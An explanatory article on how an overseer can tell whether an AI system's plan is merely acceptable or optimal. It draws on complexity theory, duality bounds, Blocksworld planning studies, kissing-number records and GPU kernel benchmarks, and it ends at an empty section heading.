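# Judging whether an AI system's plan is acceptable or the best available

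## What can and cannot be checked about a plan

When an AI system drafts a plan, such as a repair schedule, a delivery route or the order in which to change the parts of a large program, someone has to decide whether to go ahead with it. That person can require the plan to be good enough, meaning that it breaks no rule and does the job, or to be the best available. Passing tests of the plan itself doesn't show that it is the best, because that also depends on the alternatives, including those nobody has proposed. People easily confuse the two standards because a plan that has passed every test appears to have nothing wrong with it.

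### Four repairs and ten days

For example, a maintenance team might have 10 staff-days and four repairs to choose from. The team does each repair once and completely, or not at all.

| Repair | Value | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 |
| B | 36 | 4 |
| C | 24 | 3 |
| D | 21 | 3 |

The values are points on whatever scale the team's manager uses. An AI system proposes B, C and D, which together take all 10 days and are worth 81 points.

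The manager here is the *overseer*, the person or system that decides whether a plan may go ahead. The AI system is the *planner*, which searches for plans and proposes one or more. A *plan* is a choice of actions, in this case a list of repairs, or a sequence of actions if order matters. A *constraint* is a condition that every plan must meet, such as the 10-day budget or a safety rule. The *objective* is the quantity the overseer wants to maximize or minimize. A plan that meets every stated constraint is *feasible*, and it is *acceptable* if it also reaches the minimum objective value the overseer has set. The plan to repair B, C and D is acceptable if that minimum is 75, but only feasible if it is 85. A feasible plan is *optimal* if no other feasible plan does better on the objective, so several plans can tie as optimal.

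*Best available* is weaker than optimal. It means the best plan the overseer could get with the time, information and planners at hand. If the only planner ran for a minute, B, C and D may well be the best available plan. An hour's run or a second planner may turn up something better. The optimal plan depends only on the four repairs, their values and the budget, so it stays the same whether or not anyone finds it. A planner can even find it by luck without anyone being able to tell that it is optimal.

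### One plan against all the others

The overseer can check the proposal's cost and value with two sums, 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and 36 + 24 + 21 = 81. To show that no other plan within the budget has a higher value, the overseer has to rule out every other combination of repairs. This is easy with four repairs, because each is either in the plan or out of it, which gives only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. But every extra repair doubles the count. Forty repairs give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need almost 13 days. With sixty repairs, it would need more than 36,000 years, while checking a plan against the budget would still take one sum of at most sixty numbers.

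Professionals who solve such problems don't go through the whole list. When the durations are small whole numbers, an algorithm can fill in a table with a row for each repair and a column for each number of days. For 40 repairs and 10 days, the table has only about 400 cells. This method depends on the numbers being small and the repairs not interacting. If doing B shortens C, or A and D need the same crane, the table may no longer work, and real plans have many such interactions. The trillion therefore shows how fast the number of plans outgrows any method that has to look at each one, not how much work every case requires.

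The arithmetic reflects a difference in logic: "this plan is feasible" is a claim about one plan, while "no better plan exists" is a claim about all of them. A single better plan refutes the second claim (here the pair A and B would do), and the overseer can check that refutation as easily as the original proposal. No comparably simple check can establish the claim. An overseer who has examined a million alternatives and found none better has some reason for confidence, but the next one may still be better.

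*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the mathematics of planning and allocation, describes a procedure that shows the asymmetry. Any optimization problem can be restated as the yes-or-no question of whether some feasible plan reaches a given target. Someone who could always get a correct answer could find the optimal value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In the repair example, that value must lie between 81, which the planner has already reached, and 131, the total for all four repairs, so at most six questions would find it. A yes at the optimal value and a no one point above it together establish the optimum. The yes comes with a plan whose value the overseer can add up, but the no comes with nothing the overseer can check.

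Checking that a plan is feasible isn't always easier than checking that it is the best available. Anyone can tell from a plan whether it takes at most 10 days. But to check that a plan "does not overload the building's wiring under any pattern of use", an overseer has to rule out an overload under every pattern, just as checking that no better plan exists means ruling out every alternative. Many safety rules are of this kind. Overseers can usually check feasibility because people tend to write constraints that they know how to test.

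### NP and coNP

Computer scientists place these two kinds of claim in classes called NP and coNP. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, rather than doubling with every added item. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient procedure can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes has a short *certificate*, which is evidence supplied with the answer that lets a checker confirm it efficiently without redoing the search. "Is there a plan worth at least 81 within 10 days?" is in NP, with B, C and D as the certificate. coNP is the class where every no has a short certificate. "Is every feasible plan worth at most 81?" is in coNP, because a feasible plan worth more than 81 proves that the answer is no.

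Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, study this for a broad family of problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The repairs are a small example, since each repair is represented by a 0 or a 1. Confirming that a value is optimal requires confirming both that some plan reaches it, which is an NP claim, and that no plan exceeds it, which is a coNP claim. Questions that combine the two in this way form the class DP. Bulut and Ralphs argue that the combined question suits optimization more naturally than the NP question alone, which is the usual basis for analysis.

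Mathematicians have proved part of this picture and only conjecture the rest. For this family, they have proved that deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as any other NP question, because each of those can be efficiently translated into it. They have also proved that deciding whether a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete, even for choices as simple as picking items under a budget. If "no better plan exists" always had a short proof, so would every true claim of the coNP type, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Bulut and Ralphs note that researchers think it highly likely that the classes differ, but nobody has proved this or the more famous conjecture that P and NP differ. If P did equal NP, coNP would equal both, and an overseer could in principle check optimality efficiently. The claim that optimality has no short proof in general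 is therefore a conjecture, though specialists widely support it.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by one of its internal Claude models that VP and VNP, two classes related to P and NP, differ. Those classes concern calculations with polynomials. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that the paper leaves P versus NP open.

The conjecture is also about worst cases. Many plans have short proofs of optimality; in the repair example, a few lines prove that 86 is the most any plan can reach. If the conjecture holds, no kind of proof stays short for every case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, distinguishes the formal conjecture from the looser idea that whatever a computer can efficiently verify it can efficiently compute. According to the post, AI and other advances in computing are already bringing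 most of the good that P = NP would have brought in the looser sense. For planning, that would mean that planners get very good at finding strong plans while the overseer's task stays almost as hard, because a strong plan can still come without any proof that it is the strongest.

### Linear programs, where a short proof always exists

The overseer is better off with linear programs, a large and useful class of problems. In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers, and the quantities can be fractional. Suppose a contractor has 4 hours to divide between two jobs. The first pays 3 an hour and offers at most 2 hours of work, and the second pays 2 an hour. If x and y are the hours spent on the first and second jobs, the contractor wants to maximize 3x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2. Spending 2 hours on each job earns 10.

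We can prove that 10 is the most any plan can earn without checking every way to divide the hours, of which there are infinitely many. Doubling the limit on total hours, x + y ≤ 4, gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the limit x ≤ 2 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, and 3x + 2y is the amount earned.

The whole proof consists of two multipliers, 2 and 1. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) describes certificates of this form, where a checker multiplies the constraints by suitable numbers and adds them up to get a limit on the objective. The multipliers are a solution to a companion problem, the dual. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) states that every feasible solution of the dual gives a limit that no plan can beat, and that whenever an optimum exists, some solution of the dual gives a limit exactly equal to it. Every optimal plan therefore has a short proof of optimality. Checking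 that proof is also quicker than solving the problem. For a program with n variables and constraints, checking takes on the order of n² steps, while the fastest solver that the paper cites takes roughly n^2.37.

The repairs fall outside this class because each one must be done completely or not at all. If the team could do a third of a repair for a third of its value, the choice would be a linear program with an optimum of 94. For whole repairs, 94 is only an upper bound.

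### Every check depends on what somebody wrote down

Researchers in automated planning can check both that a plan works and that it is the best available. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe a task by a list of facts that may or may not hold, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, facts it requires and facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. One program steps through the plan, confirms that it works and adds up its cost. A separate program uses that cost and a certificate from the planner to confirm that no plan with a lower cost exists. According to Dold and colleagues, checking that plans work is routine, while certifying that they are optimal is "still in its infancy". Both programs rely on the same description of the task, so neither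 can account for a fact that the description omits.

The repair example has the same weakness. The sum 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 proves that the plan fits the budget only if the repair times in the table are correct. If C actually takes 4 days, the team runs out of time. If C and D both require the power to be off while the building is open, and nobody wrote down that the power must stay on, the plan meets every written constraint but the team can't use it.

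Errors in the objective can do as much damage. Bulut and Ralphs study inverse optimization, which keeps the constraints fixed and finds the objective closest to the original estimate that makes a given plan optimal. The plan B, C and D becomes optimal, tied with one other, if A's value is lowered from 50 to 45. Spreading the correction over A, C and D also makes it optimal, with a change of less than 2 points in each. A manager who scores repairs by feel probably can't be that precise, so a proof about the best plan for these scores may be a poor guide to the best plan for the building.

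More rigorous proof doesn't remove the dependence. Anthropic's result on VP and VNP came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. According to NDTV, Anthropic warns in its documentation that Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statements encoded in the files, which leaves open whether those statements capture everything claimed in the paper. No human mathematician had yet checked the proof. Likewise, someone still has to compare the problem encoded for a plan with the real one.

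### What an overseer can do about it

An overseer who can't rule out the existence of a better plan can require the planner to supply evidence about all the alternatives. This evidence may be a full proof that the plan is optimal, or a *bound*, which is a score that no feasible plan can beat. A bound can be proved without finding the optimal plan. The overseer then doesn't have to settle hard cases, because it can reject any plan that lacks this evidence. But it may also reject excellent plans when no short proof exists or the planner fails to find one.

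It can also ask for rival plans from a *challenger*, a second planner whose task is to beat the proposal. This helps because a single better plan is easy to check. If the challenger finds no better plan, the proposal may be optimal, or the challenger may have searched badly.

Instead of asking for the best plan, the overseer can announce an *acceptance threshold*, and accept any feasible plan whose value is above it. The overseer then only has to check individual plans, which it can usually do. It loses whatever value a better plan would have added, and it can't tell how much that is from the fact that a plan passed the threshold.

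## How far acceptable plans fall short of the best

A manager who accepts B, C and D in the repair example gives up 5 of a possible 86 points, or about 6%. In most real cases, nobody knows the value of the best plan, and a person who accepts a different one may never learn how much they gave up. AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how common such hidden losses are.

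### One hose or two

Christiano thinks that judging work is generally easier than producing it. A reader can recognize a good computer science paper without being able to write one, and checking that a quantum computer works is much easier than building one. If this is widely true, people can give AI systems difficult work, including research on making AI safe, and check the results.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his differences with Christiano about AI to one belief. He expects that if he picked an object in his house at random, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to remove. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth thinks the same will happen with safety research that people delegate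 to AI.

One commenter replied that anything can look improvable after enough research, and that buyers have only a little time for each purchase. This suggests that Christiano and Wentworth could both be right. Christiano's examples are mostly about whether a piece of work is good, while Wentworth complains that the work isn't as good as it could have been. A buyer can correctly judge that the work is good while knowing almost nothing about how much better it could have been.

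Portable air conditioners were identified in 2022 as a case that could be tested. A model with one hose takes air from the room, heats it and blows it out of the window. Warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. With a second hose, the machine can draw the air it heats from outdoors instead. A buyer can tell that a one-hose unit works by feeling the cold air, but can't tell how much colder the room would be with two hoses.

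Christiano had a rough formula for the loss:

share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust − indoor temperature)

The bottom of the fraction reflects the heat each batch of exhaust air carries out, and the top reflects the heat brought in by the air that replaces it. If it is 100°F outdoors and 70°F indoors, and the exhaust leaves at 130°F, the machine loses 30 ÷ 60, or half, of its cooling.

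Wentworth preregistered a test, meaning that he published the method and the predictions before running it. The measure was the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. Christiano predicted that a second hose would increase it by 33 to 43%. Wentworth predicted at least 50%, with a median estimate of 100%. He then attached a cardboard second hose to his own unit and hung thermometers around the room. Wentworth (2022), in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, reported these differences:

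| Fan setting | One hose | Two hoses | Advantage of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were too high. Wentworth conceded that his main prediction was wrong, but then argued that the measure had failed. Even with the air conditioner off, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighboring rooms were cool, so much of the difference he had planned to measure did not come from the air conditioner. Compared with the room when the unit was off, running it on high fan lowered the temperature by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, about twice as much. Christiano's formula, with measured temperatures in place of his guesses, gives an advantage of 75 to 180%, which fits this second analysis much better than the first.

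Wentworth hadn't registered this reanalysis, and he told readers to be suspicious of it. One reason for suspicion is that he measured the idle room in the evening, when it was 82°F outdoors, while most of the other tests were done at 85 to 88°F. On a hotter afternoon the idle room would probably have been warmer, which would add the same amount to both cooling figures and shrink the ratio between them. If the room had been one degree warmer, the figures would be 3.6 and 6.1 instead of 2.6 and 5.1, and the ratio would be 1.7 instead of about 2. The second hose still looks very useful, but "twice as good" is a rough estimate.

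Whether the hose is worth buying also depends on the choice of measure. Wentworth estimated that the hose costs no more than $20, for a machine that sells for $300 to $500, and wrote that he would start to doubt the purchase only if the improvement were well below 30%. The improvement was below that threshold in the registered results but far above it in the reanalysis.

Some commenters thought the ratio was irrelevant. One calculated that the single-hose unit had cooled the room to about 66°F, colder than most people want. The unit had done its job with some margin, so the commenter saw no reason to pay for more. Shoppers who want two hoses can already buy such a unit. The commenter, who had designed consumer products, added that manufacturers have to consider box sizes, available parts and how customers search for goods.

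This commenter was applying an acceptance threshold, and the one-hose unit met it. That is a reasonable way to buy an air conditioner, but the test is weak evidence that one hose is enough, because the room was only about 69°F that evening without cooling and hardly needed any. In a room that would otherwise reach 90°F, the machine might need a second hose to pass.

A better plan is easy to recognize only if the overseer can calculate what each plan is worth. In the repair example, anyone can show that A and B beat B, C and D by adding up the points. In this episode, two careful people had a specific alternative to consider and a set of thermometers, but the size of the alternative's advantage still depended on which analysis they trusted.

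### Stacking blocks with a known minimum

To measure how far AI plans fall short, researchers need a problem in which they can count a plan's steps and already know the minimum. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) builds such problems from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in automated planning. Labeled blocks stand in towers on a table, and the planner has to stack certain goal blocks into a new tower, moving one block at a time. It can lift a block off the table or off another block, and put it down on the table or on another block.

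The planner was Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. It received the rules, one solved example and a shuffled list of facts, such as which block stood on which, and had to write out the whole plan. A separate program then checked whether the plan worked.

The researchers didn't need to search for the shortest plan, because a formula gives its length. Every block on top of a goal block has to come off, which takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each goal block except the bottom one of the new tower takes two more, so the minimum is

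2 × (blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

In one of the smallest tasks, seven blocks are stacked on one goal block and three on the other, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. The formula works because the designers never put two goal blocks in the same tower, so clearing one never affects another.

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini tracks the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision. Yet they also report that in one set of tasks it found the shortest plan only 21% of the time. The detailed counts in their appendix explain how both can be true:

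| Tasks | Number | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| A single goal block, very tall towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Towers, heights and goals all increasing | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Two interleaved goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first three sets together, Gemini wrote a valid plan for 43 of 124 tasks, and 38 of those 43 plans were as short as possible. An overseer who checks validity with a program discards the failures, so 38 of 43 is the relevant share for judging the plans that pass.

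The five exceptions took between 0.3% and 70% more actions than necessary, and the worst used 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. Bohnet and colleagues write in their main text that Gemini's successful plans in this set are always optimal, but their table contradicts this. They also report a success rate of about 58% for both the first and the last set, but the counts in the appendix give 33% and 36%.

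In the last set, each tower holds two goal blocks, and the planner must take blocks from the towers in turn to build the new one, so it can't finish with one tower before starting on the next. A different formula gives the minimum number of actions. Gemini was about as likely as before to write a valid plan, but only 5 of its 18 valid plans were optimal. The others typically took 25 to 35% more actions than necessary, with extremes of 20% and 46%. For the largest task it solved, Gemini wrote a plan of 1,122 actions, which passed the validity check although 860 were enough. Without the formula, an overseer could not have told that plan from an optimal one.

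The likely explanation is that the obvious method is also the best one in the simpler tasks. There, a planner that clears each goal block and then stacks them all produces an optimal plan without comparing it with any other. When the goals interact, the same method wastes moves. Bohnet and colleagues interpret their results this way. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports something similar in the reasoning of Gemini models, which often put every block on the table and build the goal from scratch, even when part of the existing arrangement could have stayed.

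Bohnet and colleagues also compared Gemini with two conventional planning programs. LAMA looks for a valid plan quickly but doesn't guarantee a short one. The other program guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes. Both had a very short limit of 60 seconds per task. The second program solved almost nothing, and LAMA failed on the larger tasks that Gemini could sometimes solve. Even so, on the interleaved tasks with eight and ten towers, LAMA found the shortest plan and Gemini didn't.

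Corrêa and colleagues gave their conventional planners 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the model in the DeepMind study, found valid plans for 245 of 360 tasks from eight kinds of planning problem. The strongest conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, found plans for 234. GPT-3.5, a much older language model, had solved none of them. Gemini did worse than Scorpion Maidu on Rovers, one of the eight kinds, solving 16 of 45 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

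Any valid plan counted as a success, however long it was, so Gemini's score of 245 measures how often it finds an acceptable plan, not how close those plans are to the best. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan. A language model can also write guidance for a search that guarantees a shortest plan, as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did in *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026).

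*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that 83% of the successful plans from older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the minimum length. That is close to the 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the simpler block tasks. Both percentages exclude the tasks that the model failed, which are probably the harder ones. A stronger model could therefore have a lower share of optimal plans than a weak model because it solves more of the hard tasks, where its valid plans may be longer than necessary.

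The shortfall also appears outside puzzles. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares a language model's plans for using software tools with plans found by a search procedure. The search scored 9.8 points higher even on tasks where the model never wrote an invalid plan. In the tasks with the largest gap, much of the difference came from plans that passed validation but had extra steps or steps in a bad order. The models were fairly small, such as GPT-5 mini, so the strongest systems may not show a gap of this size.

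### Records that fell

The block puzzles have a formula for the minimum. In many open mathematical problems, nobody knows the optimum, but mathematicians publish the best construction found so far. Those records show what happens to a "best known" solution when more planners search for a better one.

One example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is six. In ordinary space it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the problem in 1694, and mathematicians proved the answer more than two centuries later. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact values are known only for dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. An arrangement in higher dimensions is a list of coordinates, which a computer can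 check by testing every pair of spheres for overlap.

In 11 dimensions, the record stood at 582 spheres for about 40 years, until a mathematician reached 592 in 2022. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, reached 593 (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). About a year later, AI agents on a public platform called EinsteinArena raised the record to 604 (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, 2026).

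The agents began with an almost valid arrangement, and one of them noticed that the numbers describing it were close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres. The same method worked up to 600 but no further. To reach 604, an agent had to search a wider family of arrangements. Before then, repeated failures to reach 601 would have been good evidence about the limit of the narrower family but rather poor evidence about the kissing number.

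No arrangement in 11 dimensions can have more than 868 spheres. Cohn and Li (2024) list this proven limit, and *ExpEvolve* (2026), which tests an AI system on the same problem, still uses it to reject impossible submissions. The true maximum is between 604 and 868, so a better arrangement could have up to 44% more spheres than the current record. AlphaEvolve's extra sphere and the 11 that followed barely narrowed that range.

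The range is much narrower for some other problems that AlphaEvolve worked on. In the Erdős minimum overlap problem, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. The score is that number of occurrences divided by n, for very large n. The first autocorrelation inequality concerns how low the peak can be when you combine a non-negative function with itself in a particular way. Lower scores are better in both.

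| Problem | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Later record | Proven limit | Most that anyone could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 604 | 868 | 44% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5053 | 1.50286 | 1.2937 | 14% |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | 0.37912 | 0.5% |

Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, proved the limits for the last two. For minimum overlap, three systems have improved on AlphaEvolve's value: TTT-Discover, the agents on EinsteinArena and most recently SimpleTES. None of them gained much, and no later system can, because the current record is within half a percent of the limit. Someone who had settled for AlphaEvolve's solution would have lost almost nothing. Nobody knows whether the same is true for the kissing number, because the 44% gap may be mostly room for better arrangements,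 or the limit may be higher than any arrangement can reach.

Search systems don't produce limits like these as a by-product. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* notes that its researchers had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper limits on kissing numbers.

Between March and May 2026, the agents on EinsteinArena beat the previous best value on 11 of its 15 problems. Bianchi and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with nine of those earlier values. The gain was about 0.000005% for packing 21 circles into a rectangle and 4.5% for a problem about keeping the size of a polynomial even. The largest gain, 8%, was on a problem connected with the prime numbers. The organizers had chosen that problem because people already knew substantially better solutions than the AI-found one. The agents did not beat AlphaEvolve's values on the other four problems.

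The history of kissing arrangements in 12 dimensions shows that failed attempts to beat a result are weak evidence that it is the best possible. The record was 840 spheres. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, whose developers tried to beat 840 and failed. Someone who saw AI systems get no further than 840 could easily have taken it for the maximum. In June 2026, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) presented an arrangement of 841 spheres, along with one of 842 in which spheres overlap very slightly, a flaw its discoverers hadn't been able to repair.

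*New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) recounts that an AI system called PackingStar set records in these dimensions and that others have since improved them. In September 2026 Yang and colleagues reported that an AI research system at Zhejiang University had found new records in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. Each is at most 1% above the previous record, and in two cases the gain is a single sphere out of about 200,000. They conclude from their searches, as the move from 600 to 604 also suggests, that an arrangement that seems impossible to improve in one mathematical description can have room for more spheres in another.

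These are famous problems with small communities of people and machines working on them, so we can't infer from them how far an ordinary repair schedule falls short. An ordinary plan gets much less scrutiny than a published record, so we might expect it to have more room for improvement, but many practical problems are also easier. *Epi* (2026) gives one hint that the pattern extends to practical planning. Of the 100 record constructions its AI agent reports, 97 are geometric packings, but one is in vehicle routing, the problem of planning delivery rounds.

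### Code that passes its tests

All the comparisons so far measure how much better another plan could be, assuming that the validity check is right. When people reject AI work that has passed its checks, the checks themselves may be the problem. In a 2026 study, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that software maintainers would in many cases not merge AI-written code into their projects even though it passed its tests.

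A maintainer can object to code that passes its tests for two different reasons. The code may break something the tests don't cover, or ignore an unwritten rule that everyone on the project follows. In that case the list of constraints was incomplete, and the code only looked feasible. Alternatively, the code may be feasible but slower or more complicated than it needs to be, and the maintainer objects because a better version seems possible.

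We can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the maintainer would still refuse if no better version existed. A maintainer who has found a security hole would refuse anyway, while one who finds the code clumsy would probably accept it. In the repair example, a manager who learns that C and D would cut the power to an occupied building has to reject the plan of B, C and D even if every alternative is worth less. A manager who learns about A and B rejects the same plan only because those two repairs are worth five points more.

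The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a constraint is missing, someone can add it to the list, and every later plan that violates it will fail the check. Adding the constraint can be hard. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code, where stating exactly what the code should do may take as much work as writing it.

Adding tests won't rule out a plan that works but is worse than it could be, unless one of them sets a minimum for quality, and then the overseer has to decide how high to set it. The 1,122-action plan for stacking blocks would pass any number of further tests of whether it works. Comparing it with a shorter plan, or with the minimum length any plan could have, would show the waste. A similar limit is sometimes known for software. For example, the top speed of a graphics processor limits how fast any program can run on it.

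## Bounds on what any plan could achieve

The usual way to get a bound is to solve an easier version of the problem, which mathematicians call *relaxing* the problem. If the overseer drops one constraint, every plan that was feasible before is still feasible, and some new ones become feasible too. So no plan for the real problem can be worth more than the best plan for the easier one.

In the repair example, the crudest relaxation drops the 10-day budget. The team can then do all four repairs for 131 points, so no real plan can be worth more. That bound is too loose to help a manager much in judging a plan worth 81. The earlier bound of 94 comes from a better relaxation, which keeps the budget but allows partial repairs. The team then does A, B and a third of C, for 50 + 36 + 8 points.

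### A price for each staff-day

The manager can also reach 94 by keeping the repairs whole and deducting points for each staff-day they use. If the deduction is 8 points per day, a repair's surplus is its value minus 8 times the number of staff-days it takes.

| Repair | Value | Cost at 8 a day | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| D | 21 | 24 | −3 |

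A plan's value is the cost of its days plus the surpluses of its repairs. A plan within the budget uses at most 10 days, so its days cost at most 80. Its surpluses add up to at most 14, the total from A and B, because C adds nothing and D subtracts 3. So no plan within the budget can be worth more than 80 + 14 = 94.

The overseer can confirm this with a few lines of arithmetic, without checking any combination of repairs. With forty repairs, the table would have forty rows.

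Any price of zero or more gives a valid bound, no matter who chose it or why, so the overseer can use a price suggested by the planner without trusting the planner. A badly chosen price only makes the bound higher. In this example, a price of 7 gives 96, a price of 9 gives 95, and a price of zero gives 131 again. No price does better than 8.

### Reading the gap

The gap compares the plan with the bound:

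gap = (bound − value of the plan) ÷ bound

For B, C and D it is (94 − 81) ÷ 94, or 13.8%, so the plan achieves at least 86.2% of the best possible value. Some people divide by the plan's value instead, which gives 16%, the most by which anyone could improve the plan. The 44% for kissing arrangements in 11 dimensions was calculated this way. If the objective is to minimize a cost or a running time, the bound is a lower limit, so it is subtracted from the plan's value.

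The 13.8% gap overstates how much worse the plan is than the best one. The best plan, A and B, is worth 86, so of the 13 points between the plan's value of 81 and the bound of 94, five are due to the weak plan and eight to the loose bound. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, express this distinction as an inequality, in which an electricity schedule's distance from the optimum is at most its distance from the bound. The overseer can calculate only the distance from the bound. A manager who received A and B would still see a gap of 8.5%, with nothing to show that the plan was optimal.

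To find out what a gap consists of, someone has to shrink it, either with a better plan, which proves that part of the gap was room for improvement, or with a tighter bound, which proves that no plan could have achieved part of it. The prices suggest where to look for a better plan. The 13-point gap is the surplus of 10 on A, which the plan leaves out, plus the loss of 3 on D, which the plan includes. The planner should therefore try adding A and dropping D, and the plan with A and B is indeed better. Its whole gap is the price of one unused day, which is too short for any repair.

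Electricity market operators already accept plans on this basis. According to Eldridge and colleagues, the operators' scheduling software stops when it finds a schedule within a preset tolerance of the bound, or when it runs out of time.

### The least time a program could take

This method suits AI-written code for graphics processors (GPUs) because the hardware sets a bound on how fast the code can run. A *kernel* is a small program that does one step of a larger calculation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers inside an AI model. AI agents now write kernels, test them and rewrite them to run faster. People have usually judged the results by speedup, which is how many times faster the new kernel runs than an existing program.

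*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) compares kernels with the limits of the hardware instead. The benchmark, which the chip maker NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 235 tasks from 124 AI models. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", the engineers' name for the fastest that a chip could do a job.

Each task comes with a reference program that defines the calculation but isn't necessarily fast. A tool called SOLAR runs this program and records its operations and the sizes of its tables. SOLAR then translates each operation into a standard notation, from which it counts the arithmetic steps and the bytes of data that must travel between the chip and its memory. If an operation is new to SOLAR, a language model writes the translation, and the tool tests it by comparing its results with the original's. The least possible running time is

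T_SOL = the larger of (arithmetic steps ÷ peak steps per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

The formula is a relaxation because it assumes that the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, both at full speed. A real kernel has to fetch data before it can use it, and parts of the chip often stand idle.

In one of the tasks, the kernel has to move about 126 megabytes and do 427 arithmetic steps for each byte. At the chip's peak of 8 terabytes per second, moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so the kernel can't run in less time than that.

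The formula can underestimate the minimum time. A chip has little memory of its own, so a large calculation may have to fetch the same data more than once. SOLAR can allow for this, which gives a higher, tighter bound. Even then, a kernel may be unable to reach the bound because chips slow down to limit heat and power use.

### Scoring kernels against the limit

Lin and colleagues turn the bound into a score between 0 and 1. If T_k is the kernel's running time and T_b is the time of a baseline program, then

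score = 1 ÷ (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) ÷ (T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 150 scores 0.33.

Lin and colleagues ran their own system of AI agents on all the tasks and got a median score of 0.732, with the reference program as the baseline. A kernel with this score has removed about 63% of the time that the reference program took beyond the hardware limit. It does not necessarily run at 73% of the speed the hardware allows. The kernel takes 1.37 times the minimum time if the reference took twice the minimum, and 4.3 times if the reference took ten times the minimum. The overseer needs T_k ÷ T_SOL as well as the score to know how much faster another kernel could be.

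Lin and colleagues also report, as validation, that the score has a 0.98 correlation with the share of excess time that a kernel removes. But when the reference is the baseline, the score equals 1 ÷ (2 − that share), so the correlation follows from the algebra.

Across their tasks, a kernel's speedup over the reference had almost no correlation (0.10) with its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel can be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. Similarly, an overseer who hears that a new plan is ten times better than the old one may mostly be learning how bad the old plan was.

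Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, find much more room for improvement in kernels that Alibaba uses in its own services. They calculate the limit with nearly the same formula and give more weight to kernels that take up more of the company's computing time. The best of six AI coding agents reached 10.7% of the hardware limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used.

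The bound alone can't show how much of the missing 89.3% anyone could recover. The same team later built a specialized agent that searches for longer and has a library of optimization advice. In a small controlled study, the agent raised one model's score from 0.28 to 0.42, and its kernels outperformed hand-tuned production code on both of the attention operations tested. At least the part of the gap that the agent closed was due to weak kernels.

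### Results beyond the bound

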